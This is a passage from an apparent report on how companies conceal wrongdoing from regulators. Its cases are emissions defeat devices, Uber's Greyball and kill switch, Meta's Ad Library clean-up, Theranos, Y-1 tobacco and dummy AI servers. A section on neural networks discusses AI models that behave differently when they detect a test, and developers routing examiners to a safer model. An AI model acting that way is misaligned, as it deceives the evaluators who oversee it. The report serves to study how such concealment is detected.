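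CurveDiff took less than two minutes per release on average, at least a hundred times faster than a laboratory test, and did not need a manual for that release. Contag and colleagues chose to look for test profiles partly because a stored curve that follows an official test makes it hard for a manufacturer to deny that its software checks for that test.

### A flagged release and an active device

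The team counted firmware images, which are copies of particular software releases. A single car model can have many images, so the results are not counts of cars or models.

| What the team established | Images |
|---|---|
| Collected for analysis | 963 |
| CurveDiff completed the analysis | 924 |
| Flagged because the code compares the drive with stored bands | 406 |
| Flagged, with at least one band in use | 333 |
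| Flagged, and the signal can affect exhaust gas recirculation | 268 |
| Flagged, and the settings confirm that it does | 247 |

The flagged images date from 2009 to 2016. They all contained code for recognising a test, but Volkswagen could switch it off by entering curves that no drive would satisfy. It had done this for every band in 73 of the images, including six for the Amarok pickup from April 2013.

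An active band does not prove that the exhaust changed either, since the signal also has to select different engine settings. CurveDiff checked this only for exhaust gas recirculation, so the number of working devices in the sample may be well above 247. The code cannot show how much more a car emitted, which has to be measured at the tailpipe. Volkswagen's website was still supplying firmware with matching bands in October 2016, a year after the company's admission. Contag and colleagues warn that other conditions may determine whether the device operates, so these releases are not evidence that the cheating continued.

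### The Fiat timer and other designs

In February 2016, a week after Fiat Chrysler stated that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test, the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe accused the company of exceeding emission limits with the 500X, a small SUV. The 500X used the same Bosch control unit as Volkswagen's cars, so Contag and colleagues looked for Volkswagen's device in its manual and firmware. They found neither the acoustic signal nor any stored bands.

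They did find that the 500X's software had two schedules for cleaning its nitrogen oxide trap. The manual labelled them "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving". The homologation schedule could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, and only until the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, the real-driving schedule cleaned the trap less often, which saved fuel and reduced the load on the soot filter. Because official tests are short, the software did not need to recognise them. In 2017 Fiat Chrysler had still not acknowledged that the car had a defeat device.

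CurveDiff could not have found this timer, because a timer does not use a pair of curves. Like antivirus software that looks for known viruses, it searches for a known pattern, so it may have missed something else in the 518 images it did not flag. A manufacturer could also recognise a test from the car's speed or torque, or from the standard temperature of a laboratory. It could also over-inflate the tyres for the test, which would leave no trace in the software.

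*Stellungnahme zum Beweisbeschluss SV-3* (Domke, 2016), written evidence to a Bundestag committee of inquiry, describes similar software from another manufacturer. The software cleaned the exhaust well only at engine loads and speeds typical of the European test, with the air near the test's usual temperature and the car below an altitude of about 850 metres. Unlike Volkswagen's, this car could return to its clean mode if the driver went back to driving as in the test, but this rarely happened on real roads.

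Domke wrote that there is a gradual transition from tuning an engine for ordinary driving, through tuning it for the test, to switching modes deliberately. He suggested signs that could reveal a device even if its design is unfamiliar. Emissions may jump when the engine's condition has barely changed, or briefly crossing a limit may make them worse for the rest of the drive. An examiner who found either sign would still have to ask whether the change was needed to protect the engine.

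### Code as evidence in court

Domke went on to analyse dozens of engine programs, some of them as a paid expert. On 29 December 2025 he described this work in *10 years of Dieselgate*, presented with Karsten Burger, a court-appointed expert, at the same annual conference where he had spoken in 2015. Domke reported that courts "more often than not" judged the suspicious logic he found to be a defeat device. This is his own summary, and it cannot show how common such devices are, because the cars were not a random sample. Burger discussed the difficulty of documenting such software in expert reports that will stand up in court.

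An analyst and a manufacturer can agree on what the code does and still disagree about its purpose. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2021) published a report in which Domke, working on behalf of an American law firm, documented eight previously unknown defeat devices in a Mercedes E-Class. According to MercedesBlog's *Mercedes accused again of using emission cheat devices*, a Mercedes spokesman replied that the calibrations were known and were not illegal when seen as part of the whole emission control system.

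The English case against Mercedes and four other carmakers depended on the same question. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. Lady Justice Cockerill rejected this in July 2026. She held that a control is a defeat device only if it detects the test and is meant to make the emission controls work better during it, according to a summary by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026). *Dieselgate England* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the court examined 20 sample vehicles using 10,000 pages of expert reports. The court found prohibited devices in three of them, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a firm that acted for claimants.

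Appeals are likely, and Leigh Day notes that courts in much of Europe read the law more broadly. If the English reading stands, experts in England will have to show that a control recognises the test. Evidence of a temperature window that happens to suit the test may not be enough.

### What the method depends on

Firmware analysis can show whether high emissions on the road had an innocent cause, which road measurements left unclear. Thompson and colleagues, who took road measurements, had to consider whether a filter was interfering with the nitrogen oxide trap. Copies of the official tests stored in the firmware are much harder to explain innocently. Successive firmware releases also show how a defeat device developed, including changes made while regulators were asking about it. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled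 them, but the code doesn't identify the people who approved them.

Outsiders could do this work because the cars were on sale and the manuals had leaked. Domke warned the Bundestag that stronger security in future control units might make such analysis impossible in any realistic time. He proposed giving authorised outsiders supervised, read-only access to the software, as Microsoft does with the Windows source code. Manufacturers object that this could expose intellectual property and help thieves and tuners. Domke answered that read-only access need not let anyone alter the software and could leave out the anti-theft data.

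Even with access, a regulator would need to know where to look. By 2016 manufacturers had to give the German authorities enough documentation to check for illegal devices, but Domke thought that examining every model without a specific suspicion would take an enormous amount of staff and money. Bosch's manuals had shown Volkswagen's bands since 2007, but regulators learned of the cheating from measurements on the road. Contag and colleagues could build a fast search only after others had discovered the device, and the search then helped them find the same design in hundreds of releases.

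### Neural networks

Domke and Burger dislike the term "black box" for engine computers, because they are "just machines running software". An AI model runs on software too, but that software doesn't set out the model's behaviour as readable conditions. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it can be identical for a model that behaves well and one that behaves badly. The difference is in the weights, which can number in the billions, and none of them has a name like "acoustic condition" in a manual. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the cause may be spread over many weights, and the model may be responding to cues that nobody has listed, so a search like CurveDiff's would have no stored test to match.

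Weights do have one advantage for an examiner, who can run the model on any input, as often as they like, given enough computing power. Contag and colleagues could read the firmware but could not easily run it. Having the weights makes paired comparisons easy, provided the examiner can think of inputs that the model does not detect as tests. Researchers are also developing ways to interpret the activity inside a network, and have tried them on models with deliberately hidden behaviours.

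Such a behaviour would be weaker evidence of intent than Volkswagen's curves were, because it can arise in training without anyone's knowledge. To show concealment, an examiner would also need the training data, internal test results or messages between staff.

A developer that wanted to deceive an examiner might not need to change the model's weights. The code around the model passes on users' questions, adds instructions and filters the answers. It could also send requests from an examiner's account to a safer version of the model. An examiner could read that code much as Domke read Volkswagen's, but would have to get it from the developer.

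## Insiders and leaked documents: Uber's Greyball and Meta's Ad Library

Road tests and firmware analysis worked on Volkswagen because anyone could buy the cars and their control units. Uber's Greyball program ran inside the company's own service and showed some users a false view of it based on their accounts, so outsiders had nothing comparable to buy and take apart. It became public in 2017 because current and former Uber employees described it to a newspaper. Leaked files later detailed a second Uber tool, which cut off office computers during police raids. Internal documents also exposed Meta's campaign to clean up the results of searches that regulators used to find fraudulent ads.

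### How Greyball recognised inspectors

In 2014 Uber was expanding quickly into places where it had no permission to carry passengers. Officials there often enforced the rules by posing as customers and ordering cars through Uber's phone app. When one arrived, they could penalise the driver or impound the car. This method was weak because an inspector who used the app also gave Uber an account, a payment card and a location.

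Uber used this information to guess who was an official. According to Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017), Greyball could ignore or cancel requests that came from near enforcement agencies, or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. Staff could also draw a geofence, a boundary on a map that software checks against a phone's location. When Danish authorities began investigating Uber in January 2015, an internal email proposed "blackout geofences" around the main police stations, according to a 2022 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal.

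Uber sometimes knew which person it wanted to avoid. In 2014 an official in Munich rode with several Uber drivers, and the company expected the authorities to send those drivers warning letters. An operations manager wrote that the official had ridden with four other drivers "before we were able to Greyball/ban". In January 2015, Uber had a tip that the authorities in Brussels were recruiting "mystery shoppers" to order cars. Uber did not know who they were, so it blocked all newly registered users from ordering. It also told staff that if a request looked suspicious, they should advise drivers to circle around or claim to be stuck in traffic.

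Such crude rules must have turned away some genuine customers. Uber could accept that because losing a fare was less serious than having an inspector take a car off the road. Similarly, Volkswagen could accept a car that sometimes mistook an ordinary drive for a test, because failing to recognize a real test would have been worse.

Suspected officials saw a false version of the app, which staff sometimes called "Fake View". It showed no cars nearby, or phantom cars that never arrived. Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, who then managed Western Europe for Uber, explained in an October 2014 email why this was better than closing the accounts. A greyballed user, he wrote, was "likely to think that there's just no supply out there". A banned user would know that Uber had singled him out and could ask why. Any customer might see an empty map on a busy evening, so an official was less likely to notice anything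 unusual.

Greyball belonged to VTOS ("violation of terms of service"), a wider effort by Uber to exclude people it thought were misusing its service. Uber's general counsel approved it, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). Salle Yoo, who held that post, has said that her team developed systems to make sure Uber acted lawfully, and that she would have stopped any illegal behaviour she learned of.

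A spokeswoman for Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, said the company had designed Greyball to protect its drivers from harassment and assault by taxi drivers. Taxi drivers in Europe, Asia and South America did beat Uber drivers and set fire to their cars, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). A former executive said Greyball began as a way to limit scammers' access to the app. Other former employees said operations executives then took it over and used it against governments.

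The defence explains why Uber built the tool, but not why it used the tool on city inspectors. An examiner would have learned little from Greyball's code alone, because the same program could hide cars from a violent taxi driver or from an inspector. The evidence of misuse was in the list of tagged accounts and in what staff wrote about them.

### Four cancelled rides in Portland

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. On 5 December, a specialist on the city's regulatory staff went to a concert hall and hailed four Uber cars through the app between 5.15 and 5.45 pm. All four drivers cancelled. The specialist described this in a sworn written statement, which the city filed in federal court with its request for an order to stop the service.

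The city therefore saw something unusual on the first day that Uber, by its own later account, used Greyball there. But drivers also cancel for ordinary reasons, and a person watching one phone has nothing to compare it with. A colleague with a private phone and card could easily have ordered a car from the same spot at the same time for comparison. However, the city was in court over missing permits, and the accepted bookings already showed that Uber was operating, so the city probably saw little need to find out why the cars had not come.

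Uber agreed to stop at the end of 21 December. In April 2015 the city let it return under a trial scheme that prohibited companies from blocking city officials from their apps. This rule suggests that somebody at the city already suspected deliberate blocking. Uber removed the tags from the accounts on 24 April, the day the scheme began.

The New York Times explained the cancelled rides on 3 March 2017, almost 27 months later, when it published an article about Greyball. Four current and former Uber employees had described the program to the newspaper and supplied documents. The article also cited the Portland affidavit. It showed that the four cancellations, which until then might have seemed like bad luck, were an example of a practice Uber had also used in Boston and Las Vegas and in several other countries.

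### What Portland's audit could test

Portland's mayor and Dan Saltzman, a city commissioner, ordered an investigation, and the Bureau of Transportation reported its findings on 28 April 2017. By then Uber had admitted to tagging 17 rider accounts between 5 and 19 December 2014, 16 of which belonged to officials. Only three of the 17 account holders had tried to order a car in that time, and Uber had denied them 29 rides in all. These figures come from Uber's records, and the city's only separate evidence from that period was the affidavit.

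The Bureau also wanted to know whether Uber or its rival Lyft had evaded inspectors after April 2015, when regular inspections began. Its officers had since carried out more than 3,500 checks on taxis and ride-hailing cars. In the city, they posed as customers, ordered a car through the app, took a short ride and checked the driver's papers and the vehicle. At the airport, they walked up to drivers waiting in a holding lot.

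This let the Bureau compare drivers hailed through the app in the city with drivers found in the airport lot. A company could recognise an officer who used the app and send one of its best drivers, but it could not choose which drivers an officer would find in the lot. If Uber had been doing this, drivers in the city should have passed more often than drivers at the airport. The Bureau found no marked difference in how often drivers failed or which items they failed on. The drivers' ages and lengths of service were also similar. The Bureau had also asked for the drivers' average ratings, which might have been the clearest sign of hand-picking. Lyft supplied them, but Uber replied that it did not keep past ratings.

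The comparison was suited to detecting whether Uber sent good drivers to inspectors, but much less suited to detecting what Uber had done in 2014, because officers cannot inspect a car that never arrives. To detect that, the Bureau would have needed to compare how often officers and ordinary customers ordered rides and did not get them. It did search customers' complaints for patterns of cancelled rides and found no sign of blocking. That was a reasonable check for discrimination against neighbourhoods, but it could not show how the app had treated officers.

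Drivers who wait at airports may also differ from other drivers, which could hide a real difference or create a false one. The comparison covered only the period when Uber had a permit and so had much less reason to avoid inspectors. The Portland Bureau of Transportation warned that its failure to find evidence after April 2015 did not settle the matter, because it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

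The Bureau then surveyed 60 other agencies, and 17 replied. Seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using software to obstruct them, and four said they had evidence. One agency's evidence was only an impression that drivers took twice as long to reach undercover inspectors. The agencies answered after the newspaper article appeared, so hindsight may have shaped some of the suspicions.

The agencies' answers about their own methods are more reliable, but discouraging. Only seven of the 17 collected any data from the companies. Two of those seven said they had a procedure to verify it, but the Bureau inferred from their comments that they did very little analysis. Eight agencies inspected cars on the street. An agency that neither collects data nor inspects cars has almost no chance of noticing even crude evasion.

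### The missing playbook and the subpoena

Portland learned about the 17 accounts slowly. On 15 March 2017 the mayor and Saltzman sent Uber a letter with four questions and eight requests for information. Uber's lawyers gave a partial answer on 7 April, and the city complained on 11 April that the answer was incomplete. The admission followed on 21 April.

Uber still did not provide the software or the "playbook" that the city believed it had for using Greyball, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software*. Saltzman said that Uber had seemed to indicate that no playbook existed, and that he remained sceptical. The Uber Files, leaked records that ICIJ helped to publish in 2022, give his doubts some support. In 2014 Gore-Coty wrote to staff that Uber's tactics "to fight enforcement" were compiled in a "very good playbook". He was writing about Western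 Europe, so this may not be the document that Portland wanted.

Saltzman asked the city council for a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. The council had last sought one for information about the energy company Enron. Uber complied, and in September 2017 the city closed its investigation without finding further wrongdoing. Saltzman told Monahan that he did not believe Uber was still using Greyball on regulators or customers (*City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber*).

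The city did not fine Uber or penalize it in any other way. Its explicit rule against blocking officials dated from April 2015, after the conduct Uber had admitted, and the Bureau had found no breach since. The Bureau recommended stronger wording in the city code, so that any attempt to evade officials would lead to a fine or the loss of a permit. The US Department of Justice also opened a criminal investigation into Greyball in 2017, but had brought no charges when the Uber Files appeared five years later. The disclosure mainly affected Uber itself, which said within days of the article that it would stop using the tool against regulators. Uber says it has not used Greyball since 2017.

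### The kill switch

Uber also prepared for officials who came to its offices. The Uber Files contain more than 124,000 records from 2013 to 2017, including emails, text messages and presentations. They describe repeated raids by police, tax and transport authorities looking for evidence that Uber's services were illegal, and a tool that employees called the "kill switch".

The switch disconnected laptops and other devices from Uber's internal network. The records stayed on remote servers, but an officer who had seized a laptop could not use it to reach them or even fetch email. Staff in San Francisco and Denmark operated the switch. Two former employees said that operating it remotely protected local staff, whom the authorities might otherwise have accused of obstruction or forced to restore the connection.

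When inspectors arrived at Uber's Paris office in November 2014, Zac de Kievit, a legal executive, emailed colleagues to "kill access now", and they did so within 13 minutes. In April 2015 Kalanick gave the order himself during a raid in Amsterdam, writing "Please hit the kill switch ASAP". ICIJ found that Uber had used the switch during raids in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Romania, Hungary and India.

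Uber also had a Dawn Raid Manual with 66 bullet points. It advised employees to put regulators in a meeting room without files and never to leave them alone. Some employees used the wait to get the switch activated before the police could reach the computers.

In Paris in July 2015, the kill switch did not cut off Gore-Coty's laptop. Thibaud Simphal, who ran Uber in France, told colleagues that officers were looking through everything on it, and that the company's lawyers expected arrests if staff obstructed the search. De Kievit suggested giving the officers the computer while "in the background we cut access" to the online systems.

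Investigators could see that something was wrong when as many as two dozen screens went black at once. According to court documents, laptops and tablets reset at the same time during two searches in Montreal in May 2015. But many companies can remotely cut off a lost or stolen device, and investigators could not tell from a dark screen who had given the order or why. Bloomberg reported on Uber's kill switch in 2018. Emails in the Uber Files later showed who had asked for it to be used, and that they had done so because the authorities were in the building.

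Kalanick's spokeswoman called such tools a common business practice that protected customers' privacy and deleted no data. She said he had never authorised anything that would obstruct justice, but Uber's current management said no one should have used such software to thwart legitimate regulatory actions.

European lawyers told the Washington Post that a company is allowed to cut access before officials present paperwork entitling them to particular records, but may break national law if it does so afterwards. De Kievit wrote to Uber's leadership in April 2015 that the Dutch authorities had arrested him and accused him of obstruction. A prosecutor later said that the case of an Uber employee arrested that month had ended in a settlement. As of 2022, no authority had charged the company with obstruction. Former employees said that Uber usually supplied specific documents when investigators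 asked for them later. If so, the switch delayed investigators and limited what they could find by chance during a search. Bloomberg reported that investigators needed a second search warrant in at least one case.

### Meta and the searches that regulators ran

Meta gave regulators a way to check on it when it opened its Ad Library in 2018. The library is a public database in which anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements flooded the two sites in Japan, and Meta feared that the government would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent.

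Reuters reported Meta's response on 31 December 2025, in an article that Carrier Management (2025) published the same day. The article was based on internal documents that employees in Meta's finance, legal, public policy and safety departments had written over the previous four years. The employees had realised that Japanese officials were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams.

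To do better on this test, the staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent, from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library. Meta teams wrote that the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. One of Meta's documents recorded a prominent member of the ruling party saying publicly that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, although the documents cannot show that the cleaner search results were the reason.

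Meta then made the method part of a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, among other places. Staff compiled a long list of search terms for each country, chosen to "mimic what regulators may search for", in the words of a document quoted in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). The playbook also advised offering regulators a voluntary verification scheme a year before any expected rule, then asking for time to let it work.

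Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, leaving out those it had already blocked. Whenever an advertisement came up in a new search, Meta's systems checked it again for violations. This gave the company a second chance to catch fraud that its filters had missed, but it also meant that an official's search could lead Meta to remove the evidence the official had just found. Managers had proposed removing keyword searches, but Meta kept them because it was wary of how regulators would react.

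Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because the company also removed them from its platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in a year and denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at the company, called the practice "regulatory theater". He left in 2023, before the campaign in Japan, so he was giving an expert opinion on events he had not witnessed.

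Stone is right that Meta really removed these advertisements, and each removal helped the people who would otherwise have seen the advertisement. But the removals also made officials' searches a misleading guide to the fraud that remained. Suppose 10,000 fraudulent advertisements are running in a country and officials' usual searches find 300 of them. Deleting those 300 removes only 3 per cent of the fraud, but the same searches then find none. Stone's defence becomes stronger as the list of search terms grows, since a company that deleted the results of every possible search would have removed most of the fraud.

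Meta's conduct is therefore harder to classify than Greyball. Regulators want fraudulent advertisements deleted, and deleting them first where regulators look resembles teaching to the test. But officials were using the searches to judge how common the fraud was, and Meta's staff knew this. The campaign's stated aim was to make the fraud hard for regulators to find, so it meets this report's definition of concealment. Meta would dispute that, and no court has ruled on it.

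A regulator could protect itself with a second measure that the company cannot predict, such as unfamiliar search terms or reports from victims. Taiwan has its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms and a portal where citizens can report fraud. It also made verification compulsory and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

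### Official action against Meta in 2026

Governments reacted to the fraud more than to the cleaned-up searches. Before the December article, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands had sued Meta over scams, citing earlier Reuters reports. Singapore's government asked Meta for a formal explanation after receiving questions from Reuters for the article.

On 11 May 2026 Santa Clara County in California sued Meta on behalf of the state's people, accusing it of deceiving consumers and honest advertisers. The county based its case on its lawyers' own investigation and on public documents, and much of the detail comes from Reuters. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes Meta's description of its verification policy as "reactive only" and an internal instruction to "keep engaging with regulator on extension". The county uses the quoted documents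 as evidence of what Meta knew while it was assuring the public that it fought scams aggressively.

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, went further on 3 December 2026. It announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements that EU users had seen billions of times. The Commission believes Meta neither assessed the risk properly nor took effective measures against it. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

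Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had taken down more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. These removals do not answer the Commission's complaint, which concerned the advertisements that remained. The Commission had opened its proceedings in April 2024, twenty months before Reuters described the Ad Library campaign, so the leak did not start this case.

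### What insider evidence depends on

Insiders can reveal a firm's reasons and intent, which outside measurements rarely do. Gore-Coty explained in his email why he preferred a false map to a ban, which no test of the app could have revealed. Intent matters even more in Meta's case, because deleting fraudulent advertisements to mislead regulators looks the same to an outsider as deleting them to protect users.

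The evidence usually comes after the decisions it might have changed.

| Practice | Known use | What officials could notice at the time | When the public got an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyball in Portland | December 2014 | Cancelled rides | March 2017 |
| Kill switch | From November 2014 | Screens going dark during a raid | 2018, and internal emails in 2022 |
| Ad Library clean-up in Japan | 2024 | Fewer scam advertisements in searches | December 2025 |

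By March 2017, Uber had been operating legally in Portland for almost two years, and by December 2025, Meta had already avoided the rule it feared in Japan. Someone eventually revealed the concealment in both cases, so these cases cannot show how long concealment lasts when nobody reveals it.

To expose a hidden tool, an insider must also know what the firm is doing. Ligea Wells, an executive assistant in Uber's Amsterdam office, saw her screen go blank twenty minutes after the raid began. She texted her boss that her laptop had shut down "after acting funny", but she could explain it no better than the police could. A firm can limit how many people understand a tool, and Uber's decision to run the switch from two distant offices partly had that effect. Greyball and the Ad Library campaign were harder to keep secret because they needed lawyers, local managers and policy staff to cooperate,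 and these people discussed them in writing.

People who do know may have good reasons to keep quiet. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their superiors for years before one employee told American regulators about the software. At Uber, the former European lawyer who recalled raising objections with Yoo spoke only on condition of anonymity. Those who know most have often taken part and may fear prosecution. A French court convicted Gore-Coty and Simphal of complicity in running an illegal transport service, although neither went to prison.

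Involvement can also bias an insider's account. Mark MacGann, who was Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, advised the Paris staff to play dumb during the raid of July 2015. He has said that he was acting on express orders from San Francisco whenever he was involved with the kill switch. His involvement gives him an interest in blaming others, so his word alone would be weak evidence against Kalanick. The email in which Kalanick gave the order is much stronger evidence.

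Leaked documents are limited to what the source could copy and chose to pass on. Kalanick's spokeswoman questioned the authenticity of many of the Uber records and complained that ICIJ had refused to let her review them. In the statements Reuters quoted, Stone disputed what Meta's documents meant but did not call them false. Meta's files included briefing notes on scams for Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, but Reuters could not establish whether he had read them. The files also showed that Meta's leadership had cancelled a plan to announce verification for all advertisers, but did not give the reason.

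A regulator with the power to demand records can fill such gaps, and it can learn from a leak which records to demand. Portland had been able to question Uber since 2014, but it asked about Greyball only after the employees had told the New York Times about it. The city then obtained the number of tagged accounts in just over five weeks and the rest in about six months, with a subpoena.

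## Site inspections and records held by others

Inspectors who visit a site, like the Portland officials who questioned Uber, may not know what to ask for. The firm normally decides which rooms to show them, and they have no reason to ask about a room or product they have never heard of. At the blood-testing company Theranos, a former employee told inspectors what to look for. At the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, officials found out from a patent and customs invoices. In a pending American case over smuggled AI servers, prosecutors have not said publicly what first made officials suspicious.

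### Theranos and the laboratory downstairs

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. It began testing customers of the Walgreens pharmacy chain in 2013. Medical laboratories in the United States need a federal certificate, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance, oversees their inspections, many of which state officials carry out. Routine inspections take place about every two years, usually with notice.

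*Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos, describes one such visit. The company had two laboratories in its Palo Alto building. The upstairs laboratory used ordinary analysers from other manufacturers, while the downstairs one, which staff called Normandy, used the company's own machine, the Edison. When a state inspector came in December 2013, Holmes's deputy, Ramesh Balwani, told employees not to enter or leave Normandy during the visit. By Carreyrou's account, the inspector saw only the upstairs laboratory and found some fairly minor problems.

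The inspector saw a real laboratory upstairs that analysed patients' blood, but not the Edison, which was the new and doubtful part of the business. Theranos never sold the machine, so outsiders could not test it themselves, and an inspection was the only easy way to examine one.

Laboratories also have to pass proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows. They must treat these samples like any patient's. According to Carreyrou, Theranos ran them on the commercial analysers, although it used the Edison for some patients' tests. The staff knew which samples came from the examiners, so Theranos needed no software to recognise the test.

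In March 2014, Tyler Shultz, a Theranos employee, used a false name to report this practice to New York State's laboratory regulators. An official replied that what he described was a form of cheating, but Theranos kept using the Edison for patients for more than a year. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, sent a complaint to CMS in September 2015. Federal inspectors arrived unannounced within a week, about 21 months after the inspector's visit to Palo Alto.

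The laboratory had moved to Newark, California. Theranos had stopped using the Edison on patients' samples that summer, so the inspectors could not watch it being used, but they could read its quality-control records, which American laboratories must keep for two years. In October 2014, 29 per cent of the checks on the Edison machines had given results outside the acceptable range. The inspectors also found that the laboratory had reported 81 results of a blood-clotting test despite failed quality checks on a conventional analyser. They had to return in November to finish, and in January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its practices put patients in immediate jeopardy.

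CMS might have found some of this without Cheung. A routine inspection was due around the end of 2015, Carreyrou had been questioning the company for months, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had visited in August. But a routine visit in 2013 had missed the Edison, and Cheung could describe the machines and their faults. Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, and CMS moved to revoke its certificate in July 2016. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

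### A tobacco plant in a Brazilian patent

In early 1994 the FDA was trying to determine whether it could regulate cigarettes. American law treats a product as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body, so the agency wanted to know whether tobacco companies deliberately controlled the nicotine in their products. The companies did not have to report how they made cigarettes, so FDA staff relied on visits that the companies agreed to and on whatever they could find elsewhere.

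David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, described the results to a House subcommittee on 21 June 1994. That spring his staff had visited Brown and Williamson and asked whether the company bred tobacco for high nicotine. Company officials said it did not.

The FDA then found a Brazilian patent filing, written in Portuguese, for a tobacco plant that the company had developed and code-named Y-1. According to the filing, the leaf contained about 6 per cent nicotine, roughly twice the usual level for tobacco of that type. The filing did not prove that anybody had grown the plant commercially, so the FDA also looked for shipments. US customs records contained invoices for more than half a million pounds of Y-1, about 230 tonnes, which a Brazilian sister company had sent to Brown and Williamson in September 1992.

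Days before the hearing, the company admitted to the FDA that it had between 3.5 and 4 million pounds of Y-1 in American warehouses. It had also used the tobacco in five cigarette brands in 1993, including versions of Viceroy and Richland. It described Y-1 as a blending tool that let it reduce a cigarette's tar without reducing its nicotine.

The FDA obtained the company's admission less than four months after starting its inquiry. The visit produced little except the company's earlier denial, which became useful once the agency had documents that contradicted it. Like the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars, the patent and the invoices let officials check the company's answers. They did not show which brands contained Y-1, which the FDA learned from the company.

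According to Kessler's memoir, *A Question of Intent* (2001), the FDA also received secret help from Jeffrey Wigand, Brown and Williamson's former head of research. It is therefore hard to say how far the documents alone would have taken the investigators.

In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes under the law at the time, so the company arguably had no duty to tell the agency about Y-1. But its false answer to the FDA's question was still concealment. DNA Plant Technology, the biotechnology company that helped develop the plant, pleaded guilty in 1998 to conspiring to export tobacco seed illegally.

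### The dummy servers

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds such servers with Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and no trial has tested the prosecutors' account.

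According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

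A buyer of that many servers should be able to show where they are. The defendants allegedly used thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, in warehouses where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. False leases also made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

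Super Micro's own export compliance staff were among those checking on Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) gives a chronology, up to August 2025, of the checks that prosecutors describe.

| Date | Who acted | What happened, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro | Audited Company-1 and paused shipments after a rapid rise in sales |
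| April 2025 | Super Micro | Paused shipments again, but soon lifted the hold |
| August 2025 | Super Micro | Audited Company-1, for which Sun staged dummy servers in warehouses |
| Several days later | Commerce Department | Asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, still in force in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | Commerce Department | Inspected the stored servers, for which Sun and a broker staged some of the same dummies |

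During the August audit, Sun took photos and videos of the staged machines for one of the auditors, who was away at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, according to Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access.

For the Commerce Department's visit, Sun and the broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies and their boxes. They then packed the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed this. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

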